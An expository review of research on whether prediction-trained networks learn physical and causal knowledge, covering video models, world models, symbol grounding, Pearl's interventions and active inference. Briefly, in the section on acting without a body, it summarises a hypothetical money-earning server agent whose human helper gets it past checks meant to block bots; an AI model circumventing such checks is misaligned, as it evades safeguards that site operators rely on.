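The data included web text, uncaptioned video, captioned images, and recordings from moving robots labelled with the robots' movements. In the main comparison, one network learned from 520 billion tokens of text, and others learned from the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding uncaptioned video very slightly improved predictions of new web text and slightly worsened predictions of a different collection of notes. Adding captioned images did more harm, which Tong and colleagues attribute to captions being unlike ordinary text.

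Training on an enormous amount of video therefore did almost nothing to improve text prediction. The network may still have learned from the video about the things people write about, because the token loss is an average over all words, and few words on the web depend on visual facts that the surrounding text doesn't already suggest. By contrast, adding text improved the pictures the network generated, probably because the tests of image generation start from written descriptions.

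Video helped much more with predicting what a moving camera will see. The model receives four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as numbers, and predicts the view after the movement. To test planning, the researchers gave the model a picture of a goal and searched for the movements whose predicted final view came closest to it. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation recordings alone. With a total of 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation recordings made up just 1% of the data.

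Ordinary video seems to contain most of what this task requires, and a few recordings with labelled movements are enough to connect it to a robot's motion. But the task is largely about perspective, because the walls and paths mostly stay still while the camera moves. The training video also had only one frame per second. A cup that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so most such falls would happen entirely between two frames.

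### Balls outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can learn laws of motion by watching. They used a simulator to produce up to three million clips of each of three simple events: a ball moving at constant velocity, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. A video diffusion network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest. They then measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

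A network with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012 for constant motion at speeds and sizes within the training range. The measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010, so the network was almost perfect. Outside the training range, the network's error was 0.427. Neither more clips nor larger networks reliably reduced this error.

The networks appeared to imitate the most similar training clip. After training on fast balls that moved in either direction, a network shown a slow ball might make it reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network shown a red square might turn it into a ball, because it matched colour before shape. Kang and colleagues found that colour generally had the most influence on which training clips a network imitated, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

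A network that had learned "the ball keeps its velocity" would have predicted motion correctly at a new speed. But within the training range, interpolating between known cases predicts just as well as the rule, so learning the rule would not have lowered the loss. Something similar was true of the networks that fitted ellipses to planetary orbits. The collision clips also didn't test whether a network can infer mass from a collision, because all the balls had the same density and their masses could be inferred from their sizes.

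The networks did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, then tested the networks on combinations that had not appeared in training. When the training data covered 6 combinations, 67% of the generated clips looked physically wrong. With 60 combinations and ten times as many training clips, 10% did. This result is more relevant to models trained on real video, which covers a vast range of speeds and sizes but can't include every combination of objects.

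### Boxes at the edge of a table

Commercial video generators now produce scenes that look filmed, but a realistic look is weak evidence that the physics is correct. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced a test called Physics-IQ, which compares generated continuations with recordings of real events. It found that a model's physical accuracy was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

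*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made the test stricter by using pairs of almost identical pictures. In one picture, a box rests a few millimetres short of the point where it would tip off a table, and in the other it is a few millimetres past that point. A video model receives each picture with a neutral prompt and generates what happens next. It solves the pair only if it gets both outcomes right. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, and a model that always showed the same outcome would solve none.

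The best of 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs on average. No model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. The scores were below chance because the models generated the same outcome for both pictures in 72% of real-scene pairs and 89% of simulated ones. The models were about as likely to change their prediction after a small shift that made no difference as after one that crossed the tipping point. Larger models and models trained specifically on physical tasks did little better.

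The pictures contained enough information to get the answer right, as the scores of other systems on the real-scene pairs show.

| How the outcome was predicted | Real-scene pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, generating video | 31.3% |
| The same model, told the correct outcome | 86.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words | 87.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the picture with its own code | 93.3% |

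Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, made most of its mistakes close to the tipping point. Measuring the picture removed nearly all of them, and running a physics simulation on the measurements changed fewer than 1% of the answers. The video models could mostly generate the correct outcome when given a description of it, so their main difficulty was predicting the outcome from the picture.

Part of the explanation may be that getting this right lowers the training loss very little. Whether a box falls is at most one bit of information, while even a short, heavily compressed clip takes many thousands of bits. As with the diarist's wet grass, a network can miss such a fact and still have a very low loss. This doesn't explain why the models nearly always produced the same outcome. Video generators often use settings that favour typical results, which might have the same effect as a low temperature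 in the chess experiment.

Luo and colleagues conclude that next-frame prediction in its current form does not force a model to extract the physical state of a scene. Their results do not fully support this, because several of the models they tested denoise a whole clip at once instead of predicting it frame by frame. Also, only 59 of the 300 real-scene pictures came from footage with a recorded outcome, and the rest were edited photographs or staged synthetic images. Neither limitation explains the near-total failure on simulated pairs, where the correct outcomes were certain.

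The bias toward usual outcomes also appears with longer clips. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 videos of real accidents and cooking mistakes and cut each one at the moment the mishap became unavoidable. Video generators continuing these clips tended to turn them back into routine actions, so a stumbling child might keep running. When another model described in words, from the same frames, what was about to go wrong, the continuations came closer to what had happened.

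*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models do worse when several physical laws apply in turn, since the position or speed produced by one becomes the starting point for the next. Models that combine understanding and generation scored higher than pure video models. Both kinds did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, whereas every video model in the flip test did better on real scenes. Some of the flip test's real photographs contained familiar cues to the answer, such as a cup visibly hanging over an edge, which the simulated pairs lacked.

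### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun has long argued that predicting every pixel is the wrong task. When a car drives past a tree, the car's position a second later is fairly predictable, but the flutter of each leaf is not. A pixel loss penalizes errors on the leaves as well as the car, so a network may waste much of its capacity on leaves that mostly add entropy. He also objects to predicting tokens, because nobody can list all possible video frames and give each one a probability.

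His alternative is to predict features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a picture or clip. Because the network learns the features as well, it can omit the leaves and keep the car. It could also give every clip the same features, which would make prediction trivial. Developers prevent this in various ways, such as computing the target features with a slowly changing copy of the network.

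The best-known evidence for this approach comes from a test that psychologists use with infants, who look longer at impossible events. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, showed networks pairs of clips, one of which contained something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They checked which clip led to the larger prediction error. V-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden parts of a video, picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs in the IntPhys set, where guessing would give 50%. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance.

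That test is easier than the flip test in one respect, because the network only has to detect that something has gone wrong and doesn't have to specify what will happen. Its scenes were also fairly simple. In IntPhys 2, a harder successor from 2025, most models scored close to chance, while people were almost always right.

Defenders of pixel prediction can reply that a diffusion model generates one sharp future at a time instead of averaging the possible ones. Feature prediction can also average over possible futures, so Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, trained their network to pick the correct next features from a set of candidates instead of minimizing the distance between its prediction and the correct features.

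Tong, LeCun and colleagues combined the two approaches by using diffusion to predict features. Features from their default encoder gave better pictures and better answers to questions about pictures than features from standard image compressors. Raw pixels gave worse pictures but came fairly close on the questions, and the researchers still consider pixels promising.

A harder problem for LeCun's proposal is deciding which details a network can safely discard. A few millimetres of overhang are as small as the movement of a leaf, yet they determine whether the box falls. A feature predictor might discard the overhang along with the leaf's movement, and Luo and colleagues did not test one. Video generators may also contain more usable physical knowledge than their videos suggest. Xie and Alanwar report that a robot system built on a video generator needed about a tenth as much data as one built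 on a vision-language model.

### From pictures to words

A model could predict video perfectly without knowing what anything is called. To link words to things, it needs data in which the two occur together, and researchers have studied how these links form during ordinary prediction training.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the network, "book" in a scene description and "book" in a sentence had no more in common than "book" and "train". They then measured how much the right scene helped the network predict the spoken word:

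gain = log p(book | scene with a book) − log p(book | scene with something else)

The gain rose steadily during training in transformers. At first it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other, but this relationship later weakened while the gain kept growing, so the network had learned more than which tokens occur together. The link between the two tokens depended on a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. These heads passed information from the scene's "book" to the position where the network was about to predict the spoken "book". Switching off about seven of them raised the average loss on the word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made no difference.

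In this experiment the "scene" was itself a written description, so the network had only connected one set of symbols to another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is closer to binding symbols together than to grounding them, so they repeated the experiment with photographs, using a vision network trained without any text. The same kind of link formed, though the effect was smaller. This is roughly the sensory connection that Harnad asked for, so Mollo and Millière's objection to his proposal applies here too.

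One child's experience can supply enough data to learn some links between words and things. Xie and Alanwar cite a model that learned such links from 61 hours of video and audio, recorded by a camera on a child's head, and could apply the words to new examples. Vong and colleagues trained the model with contrastive learning rather than next-item prediction. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different representations to frames and words that don't belong together. The study therefore shows that the recordings contain enough information to learn these links, but it doesn't show whether next-item prediction would learn them.

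Verbs are harder to learn from pictures than nouns because a single picture of an open door doesn't show anyone opening it. Ma and colleagues trained a network on sets of three items: a picture before an action, a sentence describing it, and a picture afterwards. One version learned only to predict the sentence from the two pictures. Another was trained half the time on that task and half the time on predicting one picture from the other picture and the sentence.

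Predicting pictures made the network learn verbs faster. It reached the same stages of learning in about 26% fewer training steps for verbs, but only about 7% fewer for nouns. The reduction was greatest, at about 28%, for result verbs such as "slice" and "fill", which name a change that the two pictures show. It was about 5% for manner verbs such as "pet" and "lick", which describe how someone moves.

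The contrast was smaller by the end of training, when picture prediction had improved the prediction of manner verbs by 0.58 bits and of result verbs by 0.63. Those figures come from a data set whose "after" pictures were made by an image generator. The difference was clearer on real videos, where result verbs improved by 0.28 bits and manner verbs by 0.15, but nouns gained about as much as verbs. Picture prediction did teach the network something about actions in particular, because when the researchers shuffled the sentences in the picture-prediction examples, the network's choice of words depended less on the outcome shown.

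### Pictures that models fail to use

A link between words and pictures is useful only if a model relies on the picture when it should. Xie and Alanwar tested this by asking six vision-language models to estimate a marker's position on a ruler from two conflicting pieces of evidence. The models got a picture of the marker on the ruler, which was sometimes blurred, and a sentence saying that the marker lay within a range, which was sometimes wide.

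If the errors in both sources follow a bell curve, an ideal observer gives the picture this weight and gives the sentence the rest:

w = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₛ²)

Here σₚ and σₛ are the typical errors of the picture and the sentence. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the picture should get a weight of 0.8. Xie and Alanwar adjusted this calculation because a sentence that gives a range makes every position in that range equally likely.

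All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but not by enough. The best model's increase was 82% of the ideal, and the worst model's was 11%. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were just the midpoint of the range in the sentence. The models were small or medium-sized, with published parameters, so stronger commercial models might do better.

The models sometimes favoured the image over text. When the researchers recoloured familiar objects, such as by making a banana purple, the models usually reported the colour in the picture. They did so slightly less often when the question said "banana" instead of "object".

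The same researchers tested a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, in a simulator. In one set of tasks, the same scene could go with any of ten instructions. When the researchers swapped the instruction, the policy carried out the new one in 97% of trials. In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the policy could identify the task from the scene alone during training. When the researchers swapped the instruction in this set, the policy followed the task it had learned for that scene, and it completed the instructed task in 0–1% of trials. A different policy completed the new task in 28% of such trials, the old one in 30% and neither in 42%, so the outcome depends on how developers train the system.

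The policy ignored the text here, but it could just as easily have ignored a picture. When two inputs identify the task equally well, a policy that uses only one of them does just as well in training. The researchers also painted a coloured square into every training picture to identify the task, but the policy never learned to use the square, apparently because it already followed the instructions well enough.

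Stronger models still have trouble reading details from pictures, though much less than they did. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Across all 18, about 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects.

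That figure makes vision look somewhat worse than it is. About 58% of the questions included a picture, and the researchers had kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Weaker models also produced most of the errors. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right across repeated tries and variations on 90% of the groups of vision questions and 98% of the groups on mathematics and following rules.

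With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose by 42 percentage points on mathematics and rules but by only 3 on vision. This suggests that the remaining difficulty lies in taking details from the picture, since longer thinking cannot recover a detail the model missed. People, by contrast, did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning.

### Spiegel's argument against joining modalities

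The computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, that adding more kinds of data will not make a model understand the physical world. In Spiegel's view, text, images and sound are categories that designers impose, and a network that processes each one separately and then joins the results has a collection of skills that may not amount to knowledge of what the data represent. Spiegel proposes starting with a body that interacts with its surroundings and letting the ability to process particular kinds of input develop from that interaction.

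The robot policy that did not follow its instructions supports part of this argument, because it received both words and pictures but used only the pictures. The video models that could not predict which box would fall also support part of it. They failed even though they were trained on videos of a huge number of moving objects and had learned to link words to videos well enough to generate the right outcome when asked for it.

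Experiments by Tong and colleagues suggest that a network combining text and images can learn to process them with shared parts. In one version, the network selected which of 256 small sub-networks to use for each token. Many specialized in text, but later layers had more that handled both text and images than earlier layers did. The network also used nearly the same sub-networks to describe images as to generate them. This sharing developed during training without being designed, although the visual features still came from a separate encoder added from outside.

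Gemini 4 Argon is a more direct counterexample. It predicted the outcome correctly for 87.3% of the real-scene pairs, which required it to connect a picture's contents with some knowledge of when things fall, slide or fit. It may have learned that knowledge from text, and its developers also trained it in ways other than prediction, so its success doesn't show that joining modalities was enough. These are also simple problems in which a single quantity decides the outcome. Folding a shirt or untying a knot would be closer to what Spiegel has in mind.

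None of these experiments tests Spiegel's remedy, because none compares a system that acts with one that only watches the same scenes. The program that measured the picture with code found the table's edge without handling any objects, although pushing boxes off tables might have taught the video models to notice it.

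## What watching cannot settle and acting can

A video model is shown boxes only where other people put them, for reasons it may never learn, while a robot that pushes boxes chooses their positions itself. This difference can determine whether the data show what causes what, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation to express it.

### Seeing and doing

In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | drug) is the share of patients who recover among those who received a drug. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the share who would recover if every patient received the drug, whatever their condition. The "do" marks an intervention, which means setting a variable's value instead of observing it.

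Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Received the drug | Recovered with it | Did not receive it | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

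The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both severe and milder cases. But patients who received it recovered less often overall than those who didn't, because most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do.

The observed rate and the rate under intervention differ only in how they weight the severe and mild patients:

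P(recovery | drug) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same calculation gives 60% recovery if nobody receives the drug.

If the records omit severity, a model that predicts them perfectly learns that 58% of patients recover with the drug and 72% without it. These rates are right for predicting whether a patient who received the drug will recover, but wrong for deciding whether to use it. If a hospital stopped using the drug because of them, its overall recovery rate would fall from 65% to 60%.

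More records of the same kind would not help. Suppose another hospital tosses a coin to decide who gets a drug that really does lower recovery from 72% to 58%. If severity is left out, the two hospitals' records have exactly the same statistics, so this is another case where the same predictor is best in two different worlds. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarizes it as showing that observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

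Even when the records include severity, choosing between the two calculations requires knowing whether severity affected the treatment or the treatment affected severity. The table would look the same if nurses had noted severity after treatment and the drug had made patients severely ill. In that case, 80% of patients would be severely ill if everyone got the drug, and 58% would be the correct prediction.

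The first hospital could measure the drug's effect by tossing a coin to decide whether each patient gets it. Severe illness would then be equally common with and without the drug, and about 70% of treated patients would recover, compared with about 60% of untreated patients. A model trained on the trial's records with the ordinary prediction loss would learn both rates without treating anybody. The obstacle is therefore how the doctors chose treatments in the original records, and a model that only watches can learn the drug's effect if somebody else assigns treatments suitably, for example at random.

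### When a model takes its own choices as evidence

Confounding causes a further problem when a model trained on records starts to act. Suppose developers train a network on the first hospital's records, with severity left out, and let it treat patients by drawing each next entry from its predicted probabilities. It will give the drug half the time, as the doctors did. In the records, 80% of patients who received the drug were severely ill, so after giving the drug, the network will predict a 58% chance of recovery. But its choice did not depend on severity, so the patient has a 50% chance of being severely ill and a 70% chance of recovery.

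The simplest example in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model that watches the expert open box 1 can correctly predict a prize. If the model then picks a box by imitating the expert, it picks at random but still predicts the prize with certainty, which the paper calls a self-delusion.

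The error lies in one factor of the update. Let h be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the model should update differently after an expert's action and after its own:

after watching an expert: P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

after its own action: P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | h, a)

The factor P(a | h) measures how much the choice of action reveals about the hidden fact. It belongs in the calculation only if whoever chose the action knew something about that fact. Ortega and colleagues remove this factor for the model's own actions by treating them as interventions. The model can then learn about the hidden fact from the effects of its actions, but it doesn't treat its choice of action as evidence.

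They showed the effect with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best, and treats its own plays as evidence. Each time it plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that the machine is the best by six. A loss correctly cuts those odds to a third, but they still double overall, so the model becomes more confident in a machine each time it loses on it.

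In one run of 20 rounds, this model played the same wrong machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. A second run also settled on a wrong machine, and a third found the best one. When the model treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of the three runs. Three short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results.

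A language model is in a similar position whenever it continues its own text, where the hidden fact may be what the writer knew or intended. Ortega and colleagues open with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has said the menu is tacos. If a chatbot guesses that Peano taught in Bologna, the conversation then resembles one written by someone who had reason to think so, which makes further details about Bologna more probable.

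The effect is small when the model's input contains enough information. If the patient's chart includes test results that reveal severity, the choice of drug adds almost no further information about it. Large models often receive long, informative prompts, which may be one reason they don't constantly behave like the fast-food chatbot.

Training a model to treat its actions as interventions is harder than writing down the formula. In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. The ordinary prediction loss is enough for learning what the environment does next.

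This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. A fixed set of records cannot always supply those responses. If a record shows the expert opening box 1 and the model opens box 2, the rest of that record no longer applies. Another record that begins with box 2 may come from a case where the prize was in box 2. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from records alone an open problem in general, because it requires assumptions about what the experts knew.

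### Records that contain experiments

Pearl has argued that a machine-learning system cannot reason about actions if it optimizes some property of the observed data "while making no reference to the world outside the data". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, quote this argument and reply that a passive learner's data need not be purely observational. The results of an experiment still show the effects of an intervention, even if the learner only reads about them.

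A medical library could contain a report of the coin-toss trial, with its figures of 70% and 60%. It could also contain a note that doctors had mostly given the drug to the sickest patients, which is reason enough to distrust the hospital's raw figures. It would certainly contain textbooks on how to run a trial. A text predictor can learn from all three of these human-made records.

Sceptics have a reasonable answer. Lampinen and colleagues cite Willig and colleagues, who argue that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and therefore cannot generalize. By 2023 language models had the best scores on some tests of causal reasoning, but Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagreed about how the models did it. A high score on questions about smoking or rainfall cannot show whether a model worked out the answers, because they are in its training text.

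Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a network on causal relations that its training data had never contained. They built small worlds of five variables, A to E, with new causal links and strengths each time. An agent could first set each variable in turn and see what happened to the others, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained the network only to predict the actions of an expert that did this well. D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test.

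The network ran the experiments, found the new link and used it, with results close to the best possible. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched four simpler ones, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value during the experiments or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment only on those, even when it had never seen that set of five together.

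The expert in the five-variable world had no hidden knowledge, unlike the experts in the prize and frog examples, where imitation led the model astray. It experimented in a routine order and then acted on results that the learner could also see. Its actions therefore gave no information about the world beyond those results, so the learner had no reason to treat its own actions as further evidence about the world.

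Language helped networks learn harder tasks. In one, an agent saw pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in whichever property counted. It could change objects with a magic wand to find out which property that was. Networks learned this much more readily when they also had to predict explanations, such as a sentence saying that shape mattered.

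In another task, every rewarded object in the training data was unique in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied the missing information, as the sentence about the sickest patients would for the hospital.

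Lampinen and colleagues turned the wand task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next token. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the test depended on a property they had not covered, such as texture when the examples covered only colour and shape. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the new property, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

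These results show that a passive learner can learn a strategy for discovering causes that no record contains. The training data must include experiments and their results, and the learner must be able to intervene when tested, because Lampinen and colleagues found that watching at that stage was not enough. Their worlds were tiny and had no feedback loops, and the researchers gave each agent exactly the right controls. Chinchilla only had to choose from a few listed options, after the researchers had searched for examples that worked well. Designing an experiment in a real laboratory, where nobody has listed the variables, is much harder.

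### The active inference case

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that including experiments in the training data would not make up for the learner's own inactivity. Their argument builds on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will receive. It can reduce its errors by changing the predictions or by acting to make them come true. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body temperature. A person's brain in effect predicts about 37 °C, and shivering or asking for a blanket helps make that prediction correct. Some actions serve mainly to gain information, such as writing a guessed number into a Sudoku to see whether it fits.

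Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They hold that humans first build a model of the world by acting in it and then attach language to that model, whereas robot developers often start with language and attach everything else to it. Several features of organisms support the argument. These need to be assessed separately, because a feature might be necessary for knowing about things, might only make learning more efficient, or might merely be part of being alive.

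**Organisms choose their inputs.** Pezzulo and colleagues describe brain systems that estimate how informative a situation is likely to be and shift an animal between exploring and using what it already knows. The hospital example shows how much choosing inputs can help. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that the drug raises recovery from 60% to 70% or lowers it from 72% to 58%. More records that omit severity, however many, provide no information about which is true. Giving the drug to one patient picked at random provides about 0.011 bits of information on average, so a few hundred such patients would usually settle the question.

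However, the doctor could also read about a trial that somebody else ran. The main benefit of choosing one's own inputs is therefore efficiency. Lampinen and colleagues, whose results favour passive learning, cite evidence that active learning can be much more efficient in people, animals and artificial agents. But when nobody has run the relevant experiment, choosing inputs may be the only way to get an answer.

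**Organisms test their predictions by acting.** In 2024 Pezzulo and colleagues called this essential to genuine understanding, because living things must control the sensations their actions produce. Di Paolo and colleagues give the example of three-month-old infants, who can't grasp objects well or understand the goals of other people's actions. Picking up toys with Velcro mittens lets them recognize the same actions when they watch an experimenter perform them with similar equipment.

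That is good evidence about how infants learn, but infants, unlike language models, cannot learn from text. To establish a general fact about causes, somebody must have intervened or had good reason for a causal assumption, but that person need not be the learner. The case for first-hand action is stronger for skills and for knowledge of particular objects. No text records how tightly to hold a particular chipped cup. Pezzulo and colleagues use the request to pass a fragile cup carefully to show what a robot needs beyond language, including where the cup is, whether it is within reach and how it behaves in the hand. A model can learn from text that fragile things break, but a robot needs feedback from its grip to adjust its hold before the cup breaks.

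**Organisms distinguish the effects of their own actions from other events.** When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the motor command to its sensory systems, which can then discount the expected effects. Ortega and colleagues note the parallel with their remedy and mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves. Any system that acts and learns from the results needs something equivalent, or it will misread its own choices as the slot-machine player did. A system that only reads has no actions to separate out. A program can make the distinction without a body by tracking which words it wrote and which came from the user, provided its training has taught it to treat the two differently.

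**Organisms have something at stake.** An animal must keep its temperature, energy and water within limits, and Pezzulo and colleagues argue that it understands the world partly in terms of what is good or bad for it. Developers, by contrast, give AI systems their goals from outside. This difference seems the least relevant to knowing about things, since facts such as the melting point of lead don't depend on the learner's needs. Having needs might still help a learner decide which of countless facts deserve attention, which philosophers call the problem of relevance. But *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference has not solved this problem, and neither has any other framework in cognitive science.

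Some of Pezzulo and colleagues' own evidence weakens the case for learning through one's own actions. When researchers kept the roundworm *C. elegans* from moving and recorded its neurons, the activity still passed through the patterns that go with crawling forward, reversing and turning. In mammals, some of the brain activity used for navigation appears before an animal has explored anywhere. Evolution evidently supplies part of an animal's model in advance, and the animal's movements then adjust that model to its surroundings.

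Pezzulo and colleagues concede that it is unclear which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learners may form similar representations of some things, such as space. Their 2026 position is therefore more cautious than the word "essential" suggested in 2024.

### Acting without a body

Even if a learner must act, it may not need a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as having motivation, predicting well, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that a purely digital agent could have all four.

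Ma and Narayanan think prediction needs no grounding, as language models have shown. Understanding causes requires interaction, because an agent has to see what its actions change, but the surroundings can be digital as long as they follow consistent rules. Motivation requires some way to rank states of the world as better or worse. Survival provides one for animals, but Ma and Narayanan consider it just a difficult, long-lasting goal, and think a sufficiently demanding digital goal could also provide a ranking.

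They imagine an agent on a server that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It can write programs, sell them, compare what each kind of work earns and drop whatever pays badly. A cooperative person moves the money and gets past checks meant to block bots, but contributes no ideas. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves gave a similar example in 2025, a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works.

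The argument refutes the claim that a system needs a body to intervene. An agent that emails instructions to a laboratory and reads the results has carried out an experiment without a body. But the argument depends heavily on how intelligence is defined, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. They also go too far in claiming that a program without interaction cannot generalize beyond its training, since Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned from recorded actions alone and needed interaction only to use what they had learned.

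They accept the objection that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. This is a bigger concession than it seems if the question is whether a model can know about kettles, because physical intuition is then harder to set aside. An agent that has acted only on websites has tested its ideas about websites, but to learn about kettles it would still need records or a person to fill one for it.

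### What competent action requires

Richens and Everitt reversed the question of whether a learner must act in order to know, and asked whether a system that acts well must already have a model of causes. The idea that it must is older than their work. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 doesn't prove that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it, though it is famous for supposedly doing so. A controller that takes the same action in every situation could satisfy the theorem.

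Richens and Everitt considered an agent that makes a decision after seeing part of its surroundings. They assumed that it still decides well when somebody changes those surroundings, knowing what changed but without a chance to practise. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment. They proved that if an agent decides optimally after every change in a large class, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that affects its success. This holds for almost all decision problems of this kind. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors shrink as the agent improves.

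*Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments, and a made-up case of that kind shows how it works. An antibiotic cures only bacterial infections and an antiviral cures only viral ones. An observer wants to know what share of infections would be bacterial on a ward where everyone has had a certain vaccine. The observer tells the agent that the next patient comes from that ward with probability 1 − q, and otherwise from a ward where all infections are viral. As q rises, the agent at some point switches from the antibiotic to the antiviral. At that point both must be equally likely to work:

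(1 − q) × P(bacterial | do(vaccine)) = 0.5

If an optimal agent switches at q = 0.2, the probability must be 0.625, so the observer learns the effect of an intervention just from the value of q at which the agent switches.

The original proof covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, so it would not cover giving a drug that changes recovery. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the surroundings.

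This partly supports the argument against passive learning. Richens and Everitt stress that needing a causal model does not guarantee learning one, because an agent cannot learn a model that its training data leave undetermined. A system trained only on the first hospital's records, which omit severity, cannot reliably choose the right treatment, but one trained on the trial can. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have gathered the data itself.

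A later result concerns new goals instead of changed surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can see the complete state of a small world and receives goals made of up to n steps. The agent may fail, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They proved that its choices then determine the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most:

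√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a result that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and at most about 0.024 at 1,000 steps. The proof again relies on either-or choices. For example, one could tell a robot to press a sticky switch many times and have it choose in advance whether its goal is for the switch to work at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Varying the number 30 and watching which goal the robot picks would show how reliable the switch is.

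The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about the probabilities. This fits the performance of the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, which nearly always predicted the next turn correctly but failed to navigate detours.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. The agents had learned from a log of randomly chosen actions. Random choices are free of confounding, like the hospital's coin tosses, so a system can learn what actions do from such a log even if it took none of them.

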